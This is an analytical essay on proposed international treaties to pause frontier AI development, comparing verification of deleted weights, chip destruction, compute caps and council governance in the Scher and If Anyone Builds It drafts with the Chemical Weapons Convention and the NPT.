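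Ordinary training also creates copies. The company spreads many instances of the weights over different chips and frequently saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model, so there may be copies in several places by the time the model is ready. Inspectors could demand tamper-proof logs of the whole process, but Barnett points out that somebody might still recover the weights through a side-channel attack, which works out what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

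Even an honest company that deleted every copy of a model would have no way to convince a rival government that it had done so. OPCW inspectors faced a milder version of this problem in Syria, which hid some of its weapons from them. But they could at least measure the stocks a country declared and watch them being destroyed, and a large hidden stock of gas needs storage and guards.

As a compromise, the leaders could hand their models to inspectors, who would lock them away in case the world wanted them later. This would protect the stored copies from theft but would not reassure rivals, because a sealed drive proves only that one copy is still in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Seals work there because inspectors also keep accounts of nuclear material, which would show a shortfall if somebody took some.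 Copying a file removes nothing, so similar accounts would not reveal it.

Companies might also keep their models and remove the dangerous knowledge through further training, which researchers call unlearning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this is one to five years away, calls current techniques insufficient, and warns that it may never work for advanced AI. Even if it worked, a company might still have a copy of the original model.

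### Destroying the chips

A model is useless without chips to run it. Inspectors can count chips, record their serial numbers and watch a machine crush them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with some preparation, the main problems in checking AI chips would be ones nuclear inspectors have managed before.

The Scher draft already contains a procedure for destroying chips. Owners may destroy them only under supervision and by approved methods, and must then submit a certificate. They may not salvage parts without permission, and a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. But the procedure applies only to chips that owners want to scrap. All others could stay in use in monitored buildings.

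Making the leaders destroy their chips would require finding the chips first. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to small or unknown owners. It could match only 15% of all chips to an identified building, though it looked only for the largest sites. Governments could do much better with sales records, informers and search warrants. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

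A few thousand missing chips would not matter much if the aim were to prevent large training runs, but they would matter far more if it were to make hidden weights useless. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the Scher draft would allow outside monitored buildings, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model.

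If inspectors found and destroyed 99.9% of the world's AI chips, about 20,000 would be left. If those were all like H100s, they could run more than 1,200 copies of such a model. A government that had hidden its best model on a drive and kept a few of these chips could still use the model to break into computers or plan operations, but it could not serve hundreds of millions of customers. Destroying the chips would therefore remove most of the leaders' economic advantage but leave them some of their military advantage.

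Destroying 20.2 million chips would mean losing around $630 billion of hardware at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, though many of the chips are cheaper or more expensive models. Countries that rent computing from American companies would lose the service. Scher and colleagues decided against destruction because they think governments can monitor chips well enough, which would let the world keep benefiting from existing AI. They concede that destruction would have a large advantage if governments also closed down the industry that makes the chips, because a country that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild.

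Governments could also switch the chips off. Barnett suggests this as a last resort if nobody trusts the monitoring equipment, with inspectors from rival countries checking that the chips have no power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete shutdown would be reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. Latecomers might compare this to the chemical reserve that Bush wanted in 1989, because the leaders could start using their chips again very quickly.

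### Closing the factories

Destroying chips would achieve little if factories kept making them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. At that pace, nine months of sales would replace everything inspectors had destroyed.

Closures would be the easiest of these sacrifices to confirm. Inspectors would have to watch only TSMC in Taiwan, its Dutch equipment supplier ASML, and three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could halt production altogether. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because the plants are too large and complex.

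The United States and China lead in AI models, but most of these factories belong to companies in other countries. Two of the three memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Closing the plants would badly hurt Taiwan and South Korea. The owners could keep them partly open, because the same processes also make chips for phones. Even so, much of the economic loss would fall on countries that supply the leaders, whereas the CWC made each possessor give up its own weapons plants.

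The Scher draft would keep the factories open under inspection. Its council could limit each year's output to what is needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. Parties could usually sell chips to one another, but selling chip-making equipment would require the consent of the whole council, which at first would be the United States and China. Countries with factories could therefore keep them, but a country without any would need permission from both powers to buy the machines, which makes the arrangement much closer to the NPT than to the CWC.

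### What the staff know

A treaty cannot make people forget how to do their jobs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not meant to. American and Russian chemists kept their knowledge of nerve agents after their countries destroyed the stockpiles. Knowledge probably matters more in AI, because a skilled team with enough chips could retrain a deleted model.

The leaders could give up this advantage by publishing what they know. That would help latecomers more than anything else on the list, but it would also help anyone who wanted to break the ban. The Scher draft instead forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research. If officials put a company's secret training methods in that category, people who didn't already know them could never learn them.

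Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI development. They quote David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power. The draft's interviews with researchers could show what someone was working on, but they cannot confirm that a person has given up an idea.

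Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying a few thousand AI researchers to do other work would cost far less than scrapping chips. The researchers would also keep their knowledge, at least until they retired.

An AI pause is supposed to end. The Chemical Weapons Convention is permanent, so its negotiators did not have to consider who would be ahead when it ended. The Scher draft is meant to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, possibly for decades. A leader that had kept its weights, chips and staff could then resume where it stopped, and would probably still be ahead. A very long pause would weaken this advantage, since chips last only a few years and staff forget what they knew.

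### Stopping before there is anything to destroy

Barnett would prefer governments to stop training before anyone builds a model too dangerous to leave in use. Nobody would then need to confirm that such models had been deleted, and people could keep running existing models. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to supervise inference as well. They could look for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips.

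This is the strongest of the replies on safety, because it depends on spotting huge training runs rather than tracing every copy of a file. It does nothing for equality, because it lets the leaders keep everything they have.

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially speed up the development of other dangerous models. Some of today's models may already meet that description, and if so, a treaty would need controls on inference from the start.

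Such controls might suit latecomers better than a cap on training alone. If officials left the most capable closed models off the approved list, their owners could not use them in any monitored data centre. The owners might still have hidden copies, but could run them only on hidden chips. The leaders would lose most of the commercial value of their best models without anyone having to prove that the files were gone.

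## Whom a common compute cap would hold back

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be the same for every country, but a company with a million H100s could reach it in about half an hour, while a university with sixteen would need four years. A country's loss under the cap would depend on how many chips it has, how many it could have bought later, and what the rest of the treaty lets it do with them.

### Who has the chips

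Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, but nearly all the advanced ones pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from such records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The American share is growing, and was 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

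Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's shares would place about 12.3 million of these in the United States, 1.7 million in China and 3.1 million everywhere else. The total must be higher by now, because it has more than tripled each year since 2022.

China's figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own numbers for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little is public. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

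China's share of the world's computing resources also depends on what is measured. Everlyn and colleagues expect China to end 2026 with more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, over a fifth of the total, against 56 in the United States, 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and 2 in Latin America. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only a tenth of the computing power, because many of its chips are weak. A compute cap counts operations, so the share of computing power is the relevant one.

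Other rich countries have surprisingly little compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an academic survey, found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch had identified just over 60 very large AI data centres, built or under construction, three of them in China.

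National totals also don't show who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Some of that computing power is located in other countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they do the work. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, mostly under foreign ownership. Liu and Turobov point out that neither being home to the headquarters nor hosting the work is enough to give a government control. A country can therefore have many data centres on its territory and very little say over what they are used for.

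### What each country could still train

At 50% utilization, a typical rate for a well-run cluster, an H100 performs about 4.3×10^19 FLOP a day. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days but would need 64 years to reach 10^27, twice the compute of the largest known training run.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
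| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |
| 5,400 | 4 days | 14 months | 12 years |
| 24,000 | 23 hours | 14 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |

(Scher and colleagues give two years for 16 chips to reach the cap, which is right if the chips run at full speed.)

Training a model at the cap in three months takes about 260 chips, which would have cost some $8 million in 2025, before electricity, networking and engineers. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes 260,000 chips and $8 billion. A poor government that badly wanted its own model could probably raise $8 million but has no hope of raising $8 billion, so a treaty that forbids the larger run takes very little away from it.

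For a latecomer, the biggest advantage of a low cap is that Kenya could train new models as large as those of the United States. Without a cap, the states with the most money can train the largest models.

The cap applies to each training run separately, so a company with more chips could train more models at the limit. In the three months a country with 260 chips would need for one such run, a company with a million chips could complete about 3,800. The company could vary the data and settings, compare the results and release the best model. The Scher draft would narrow this advantage by requiring approval and the use of approved methods for every run of that size, but it does not limit how many runs a company may request.

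### The countries in the middle

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. If JUPITER did nothing else, it could train a model of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months, but under the cap it would have to stop after 23 hours. Isambard-AI could train the same model in 14 months without the cap.

The cap would deprive a country with 24,000 chips of a realistic chance to train a 10^26 FLOP model, a chance that a country with 1,000 chips never had.

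The loss is still mostly hypothetical. Scientists share machines like these for climate models, physics and much else, and nobody bought them for one enormous training run. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models. Germany would therefore be giving up an option it has not used. India was in a similar position in 1968, when the NPT would have taken away its option to build a bomb, and it objected strongly.

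Middle powers also have less to fall back on than the leaders do. American companies would keep the large models they had already trained. A European or Japanese government that had bought chips to depend less on those companies could use the chips mainly to run somebody else's model.

The level of the cap therefore matters most to these countries. A cap of 10^26 would leave them free to train anything they could realistically manage and would hold back only the companies in the last two rows of the table. But it would also permit models a hundred times larger than the limit Scher and colleagues consider cautious, so a middle power that argued for it would be arguing for a less safe treaty.

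China is hard to class as either a leader or a middle power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of the country's largest AI sites, which Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the site can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

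If the Chinese site has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, Colossus 2 has about 1.4 million. The Chinese site could then train a 10^27 FLOP model in eight months, and Colossus 2 could do it in 17 days. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, both could train the largest legal model within about six hours. China's best models are only months behind America's, but its chip supply is many times smaller, and a limit on compute would remove that disadvantage. China may therefore gain more from a low cap than any other large power.

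### The case that the burden falls on the leaders

The United States would give up more than any other country under a common compute cap. The largest known training run used 500 times as much compute as the proposed cap would allow. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and investors are counting on much of it to produce better models. A treaty that stopped those models would end plans worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, a smaller amount in China, and almost nothing in Bolivia.

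The cap would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead in what their models can do. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than the 1.7 million estimated above for all of China. At that rate, a latecomer that buys chips every year still falls further behind. Under a cap, the leaders could not use their extra chips to train larger models.

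One drawback Scher and colleagues list for their plan is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", a loss for their own country. Treaty advocates do not usually volunteer such drawbacks, and the drafters of the NPT probably would not have written a comparable sentence about the American arsenal.

But "cedes" is too strong. The United States would keep its chips, its companies and, under the draft, its existing models. It would give up the prospect of better models, a huge sacrifice for a country that expects to build them first, but that prospect would not pass to any other country.

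Another argument for limits is that a catastrophe caused by AI could harm people in every country. This argument does not depend on how evenly the burden falls.

### The case that the leaders stay ahead

A cap on training AI models would not limit running them. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so a great many chips could keep doing what they do now. The laboratories could use their own training chips to serve customers.

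If every country ran the same free model, using sixteen H100s per copy, a country with 1,000 chips could run 62 copies, and the United States, with 12.3 million, could run nearly 770,000. Each copy could write software, design a drug or look for weaknesses in another country's computers. An equal limit on model size would not change this ratio.

The ratio may also be growing more important. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are especially good at running models. The countries that buy the newest chips gain the most, and the United States has been the main buyer.

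The Scher draft might fix the present shares in place. If its council allowed little more than the replacement of old chips, and the replacements went to whoever owned the old ones, a country with 72% of the world's AI computing power would keep 72%. The ladder-pulling charge would apply most clearly here, because a late developer that planned to build up its stock would face a limit that the leaders had not faced when they built theirs.

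Applying the cap to every country also protects the leaders from being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They reasonably conclude that a halt has to cover everyone to be safe. But a country that hopes to catch up would have reason to prefer a pause that bound only the two leaders, since the proposed treaty would forbid it to try.

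Once the pause ended, a company that still had a million chips could train a 10^27 FLOP model in 23 days, while a country with 1,000 chips would again need 64 years.

Scher and colleagues suggest demanding conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving AI safety problems, and general agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse. An internationally monitored project would also develop AI cautiously, and if all the most advanced work took place there, a national head start would matter much less. World leaders might also insist on addressing concentrations of power first, and latecomers could use that condition to ask for a more even start.

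All this assumes that the agreement ends in an orderly way. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, and that leaving the chips in place might let a country that broke the agreement move too fast for the others to stop it. If the treaty collapsed, the countries with the most chips could return to the front of AI development in a few weeks, while everyone else would need years to get there. A latecomer that had accepted the limit throughout would be no closer to the front than when the limit began.

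A long pause would shift the advantage from countries that own AI chips to countries that can make them, because chips last only a few years and none of today's would be of much use after a decade. The proposed treaties treat chips and chip factories quite differently.

### The rules around the cap

A poor country would seldom come near the 10^24 limit. It would meet the rules that support it much more often.

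The requirement to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored building would cost small owners the most per chip, although most of the inspectors' work would be in the United States. Seventeen H100s cost about $530,000 in 2025. If a yearly inspection cost $20,000, the owner of that cluster would pay nearly 4% of its price every year, while the same fee would be negligible for the owner of a million chips. A laboratory with one such cluster in its own building might also have to move it to a national centre in another city.

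Scher and colleagues have a good reason for setting the limit so low. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total, so a thousand hidden chips matter as much in a small country as in a large one. Barnett expects that if developers learn to spread a large training run over many small clusters, governments may need to lower the limit or restrict how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have. Either change would bring more schools, hospitals and small firms under the rules, while the largest data centres would already be under inspection.

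A second rule keeps chips from countries that do not join. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It treaty presents this as an incentive to sign, because members may buy and make AI chips without other countries trying to stop them. Outsiders could still rent computing power inside member countries under supervision, though the commentary adds that members could withdraw this too, along with access to AI models. The CWC also restricts trade with outsiders, but only in certain chemicals. Few countries could do without AI chips and models altogether, so we could infer little from a government's signature about whether it thought the treaty fair.

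The same treaty is more generous to countries that join. Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval. That is better than what suppliers offer now, or what developing countries got from the Australia Group after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, a supplier could still refuse to sell.

Chipmaking equipment gets no such presumption. According to the commentary, a shipment of chips affects what a country can do for a few years, whereas a factory could produce large numbers of chips for many years. A country might also join, build its own industry with imported machines, and then leave. This concern, also raised in the commentary, is sensible because the treaty would have little leverage over a country that could make its own chips. But like the Scher draft's rule on equipment, this one would favour countries that already have factories, without naming them.

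This matters even to a large country like China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, mainly because American export controls keep it from getting the best manufacturing equipment and memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Under the Scher draft, China and the United States could each veto any sale of chipmaking equipment, so China could keep other countries from catching up but could not catch up itself.

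Barnett also thinks it is much easier to keep chip production concentrated and track new chips than to find chips already sold. He expects AI hardware to spread unless governments intervene, and thinks the spread might be practically irreversible. On this view, a country that buys chips or builds a factory to become more independent makes the whole world harder to protect, even if its plans are innocent.

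Renting chips looks like the natural compromise. They would stay in a small number of monitored buildings, and people anywhere could pay to use them. A poor country might do better renting than buying hardware that is out of date in four or five years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it.

But states that rent computing power can lose access to it. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported a forecast that China's rented computing abroad would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A month later, Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described American moves to cut off China's access to those rented chips and to smuggled ones, and to stop Chinese models from being trained on American models' answers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman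 (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expect further restrictions from Congress. China is a special case because it is a rival that had been deliberately getting around the controls. Still, a government in Nigeria or Pakistan deciding whether to rent or buy would surely notice how quickly a supplier could withdraw access.

### Equal compared with what?

People who disagree about whether a cap is fair may agree on all of these numbers. Often they are comparing it with different things.

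Compared with where countries stand today, a common compute cap seems to favor poor countries. Most countries could keep every model they have and still do any training run they can afford, while the leading countries would have to halt work already under way. Middle powers would lose the option to train models above the cap. The supporting rules make the cap less favorable to poor countries, but the United States would still have to stop more than any other country.

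If the comparison is with a future without a treaty, whom a cap would hold back depends on which future one expects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15% of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5% and the remaining countries outside the United States 11%, leaving the United States about 69%. These shares would be almost unchanged from today's. If the total kept growing at last year's pace, it would multiply by ten in under two and a half years, and with steady shares, so would the gap between the United States and everyone else. Some Americans want an even wider gap. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to pull ahead while they can.

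A country on the weaker side of that gap might gain more than it loses by stopping early. Scher and colleagues warn that anyone who built and controlled a superintelligence could gain "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". After that, no rule about chips could give a small country much influence.

A common cap would be hard on poor countries if, without it, companies kept releasing good models for free and no catastrophe followed. Few developing countries train large models, but their clinics, schools and businesses use models made elsewhere. The cap would barely limit what these countries build, but they may lose a great deal as users, because the better model that somebody would have released in 2030 would not exist. American hospitals would go without that model too, but they have more doctors to fall back on. Exemptions for medical and other specialised models would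 replace some of the loss.

The cap does worst in the third comparison, which is with a fair distribution. On the estimates above, there is one H100-equivalent for every 28 people in the United States, one for every 800 or so in China, and one for every 2,100 in the rest of the world. Equal shares per person are a crude standard, since American data centres serve customers everywhere and someone had to pay to build them. But only a very unusual standard of fairness would produce the present distribution, and a cap on the size of training runs would not redistribute any chips.

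Which comparison a government chooses will depend partly on its interests. Washington would naturally measure from today, because that makes its sacrifice look largest. Singh objected to having one rule for some countries and another for the rest, and a low cap on everyone's training largely answers that objection. Chang started from how the rich countries got rich, and someone who reasons like him would point out that American companies bought their millions of chips before there was any limit on their use.

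## Who would inspect, license and decide

A treaty can set the same limit for every country and still put only two governments in charge of applying it. The most detailed draft of an AI treaty would start with a council of two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no country has a permanent seat or a veto on the governing council.

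### One vote each in The Hague

Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article VIII, each party has one vote in the OPCW's Conference, which meets every year, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General on the Executive Council's recommendation. If the parties cannot agree on a matter of substance, they have another 24 hours to try, after which two-thirds of those voting can decide it.

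The Conference also elects the Executive Council, whose 41 members serve two-year terms and deal with suspected cheating. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five and a mostly Western group ten, with one more seat rotating between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to countries whose chemical industries are large for their region. This limits the big producers' advantage, since Africa gets three of the 16 seats however small its industry is.

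A council decision of substance takes 28 votes, so any 14 members can block it. Africa and Asia have at least 18 between them.

A large country can also lose its seat. Russia almost certainly has the biggest chemical industry in Eastern Europe, but it had no seat in 2024–25, when OPCW's *Executive Council* lists the region's members as Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The United States and China had seats that year, but only for fixed terms. The council is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chemical weapons, and Sudan will lose its seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). In April 2021, according to the Syrian monitoring group SNHR, the Conference took away Syria's right to vote or stand for the council but left all its duties in place.

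States also have influence through the money they contribute. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational work would pause in December, and the destruction of munitions in Syria may have to stop too. A member loses its vote only when its debts reach two full years of contributions. The United States can therefore halt much of the inspectors' work by withholding money and still vote, whereas Malawi would have little effect if it stopped paying.

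### A right that nobody has used

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the other country cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In principle, Fiji could demand an inspection of a factory in Texas, and the United States would need the votes of 31 other governments to stop it.

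No party had requested a challenge inspection of another party by October 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a UN conference. Parties have instead requested missions arranged case by case, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia. Britain and Germany requested theirs after poisoning victims were treated in their own hospitals. Inviting inspectors in those circumstances is much easier than forcing an inspection of another country's factory.

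Many governments have not made the practical arrangements for a surprise inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists 51 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 that had given no usable information about visas.

One likely reason challenge inspections go unused is that countries suspected of cheating often have a powerful ally. Another is that the strongest accusers have other options. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions one of its targets. Neighboring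 Lebanon had no serious air force, so its only option was the treaty.

The United States has also acted on its own against Sudan. In April 2025 it announced that it had determined, under a 1991 American law, that Sudan used chemical weapons in 2024. It has since imposed two rounds of sanctions. The second, in July 2026, bars airlines owned by Sudan's government from flying to or from the United States. Flatoff (2026) reported in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* that a Sudanese national committee had found no evidence for the charge. The American ambassador replied that a domestic committee was no substitute for independent verification, and called on Sudan to give the OPCW full access.

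She was right, and the charge may well be true, since journalists at France 24 also found strong evidence of chlorine attacks. But the American sanctions also rest on a national finding, and Sudan says Washington ignored its offer to let American experts investigate. Sudan would have little power to ground American airlines if it accused the United States.

The last resort under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is also unequal. In grave and urgent cases, the treaty's council refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or force, and any of its five permanent members can veto that. So the CWC gives a small state a real say over rules, budgets and inspections, but not much protection against a great power that breaks the rules.

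### A council of two

The Scher draft would set up an Executive Council and a technical body, but nothing like the OPCW's Conference. The council's first members would be the United States and China. They would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the technical body's head. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could invite other countries to join their debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

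Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow to include other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. They leave the final membership to negotiation, in which a country without that leverage would have little to bargain with.

Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. The United States and China would each send at least one inspector to its data centre, and the company could not start until both countries had approved the run in writing. Either country could refuse or demand changes, and the article on training sets no limit on their reasons. The technical body would also share information about the run with both governments. Brazil would have no such power over a run in California.

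American companies would need Chinese approval, and Chinese companies would need American approval, which would be a major concession by both governments. The NPT requires no inspections of its five nuclear-weapon states, but under this draft the United States and China would probably be the most closely inspected countries in the world. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but a Google engineer would still have to justify a training run to a Chinese official.

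The two governments would also control the limits. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring, or the definition of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. A university in Nairobi might learn that a training run it had spent a year planning was now illegal, and Kenya would have no vote on whether the new limit became permanent.

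The treaty would depend on Taiwan's chip factories, but the draft does not expect Taiwan to join as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would then have no veto over the rules it followed, although China would.

### The earlier draft's fifteen members

The treaty published by If Anyone Builds It has the same cap on training and the same limit on unmonitored chips, but very different institutions. Its 15-member Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that all the parties would elect, taking geography into account.

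| | CWC | If Anyone Builds It draft | Scher draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all parties | One vote each | One vote each | None |
| Council | 41 elected members | 5 permanent and 10 elected members | United States and China at first |
| Vetoes on the council | None | None | Both members |
| Challenge inspections | Go ahead unless 31 members object | Need a majority | Need both members |
| Approval of training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Not applicable | By the agency | By American and Chinese inspectors |
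| Who pays | All parties | All parties | Council members |

The five permanent members would have no veto. With all 15 members present, eight could vote to send inspectors into an American data centre even if the United States objected. Appointing or dismissing the agency's head, or exempting medical models or self-driving cars from the cap, would take a two-thirds vote. The ten elected members make up exactly two-thirds of the 15, so they could do any of this over the objections of all five permanent members.

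A company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would also be better off. It could go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days, whereas under the Scher draft it would have to wait for approval. The agency could extend the deadline, but the company's government could appeal against long delays. The agency would keep the details of a declared run confidential unless it found a violation.

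India would probably still complain, because it would have to win election to the council, where the NPT's five nuclear powers held seats by right. But it would have a vote in the assembly, a fair chance of a council seat, and the means to build a majority once there.

### Why only two

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for the smaller council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and neither will join unless it can confirm for itself that the other is complying. The treaty can also respond faster to new developments if fewer governments have to agree to a change.

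Speed is a fairly weak argument for a council of two rivals. The 15-member draft gives its agency's head the same emergency power for 30 days, and allows only 24 hours to seek consensus before a majority vote. Two rivals with vetoes could easily be slower, because the council could not act at all if they disagreed about a new threshold or about Taiwan.

The argument about assurance is much better. An American president would be very unlikely to let eight other governments decide how large a model an American company may train. The United States accepted an elected council under the chemical weapons convention, but it had already decided it could do without those weapons. Anyone who wants both leading countries in the treaty has to offer them something, and control over the rules is an obvious offer.

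The commentary on the draft compares the council to the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison makes the draft look better than it is, because that board has 35 members and none of them can veto its ordinary decisions.

The obvious objection is that this would bring back the two-tier treaty. The ban on large training runs would apply to everyone, as Jaswant Singh wanted, but the draft names the two countries that would run the council and send the inspectors, and every other party would have to accept their decisions. This would do almost nothing to meet Mia Mottley's request for rules that every state has had a chance to shape.

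A defender could answer that the two council members are rivals, and that each would watch the other more closely than any international official could. A small country that mainly fears a secret American or Chinese project might reasonably trust their mutual suspicion more than a vote of its own. It might also like that only council members would fund the work.

This answer is weak because the two powers sometimes want the same thing. Neither would gain much from a third country catching up, and if they agreed to tighten the limits on everyone else's chips or research, no other government could stop them. They could also use their authority for unrelated ends. A Chinese inspector might delay an Indian model during a border dispute, and India would have nobody on the council to object. The free membership also has a drawback, because a council with two contributors would be in serious trouble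 if one fell behind on its payments, as the United States has at the OPCW.

### Whom the treaty could punish

States outside the treaty would be the first to face the draft's sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force. Every party would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them. Kenya might therefore have to stand aside while others attacked a neighbour's data centre under a policy Kenya had never voted on.

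The draft also shifts the burden of proof by treating any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption makes sense to people who fear that one mistake could kill everyone, because proof might come too late. But a ministry that trained an oversized weather model without permission would initially be suspected of the treaty's gravest offence. The draft includes a procedure for settling disputes, which is meant to prevent unnecessary attacks.

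The council could not order any measure against the United States or China, although both are formally subject to the same measures as other states. Its decisions require both countries to agree, and the article establishing it makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Either could apparently also block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead by default, and the accused state has no vote.

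Enforcement would then have to happen outside the council. China and the United States would keep their own satellites, spies and inspectors, and the draft gathers chips into declared buildings partly so that others could disable them if a country broke out of the agreement. The two countries could threaten each other's data centres, but carrying out the threat would mean attacking a nuclear power. Enforcement between them would therefore closely resemble the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed without any treaty.

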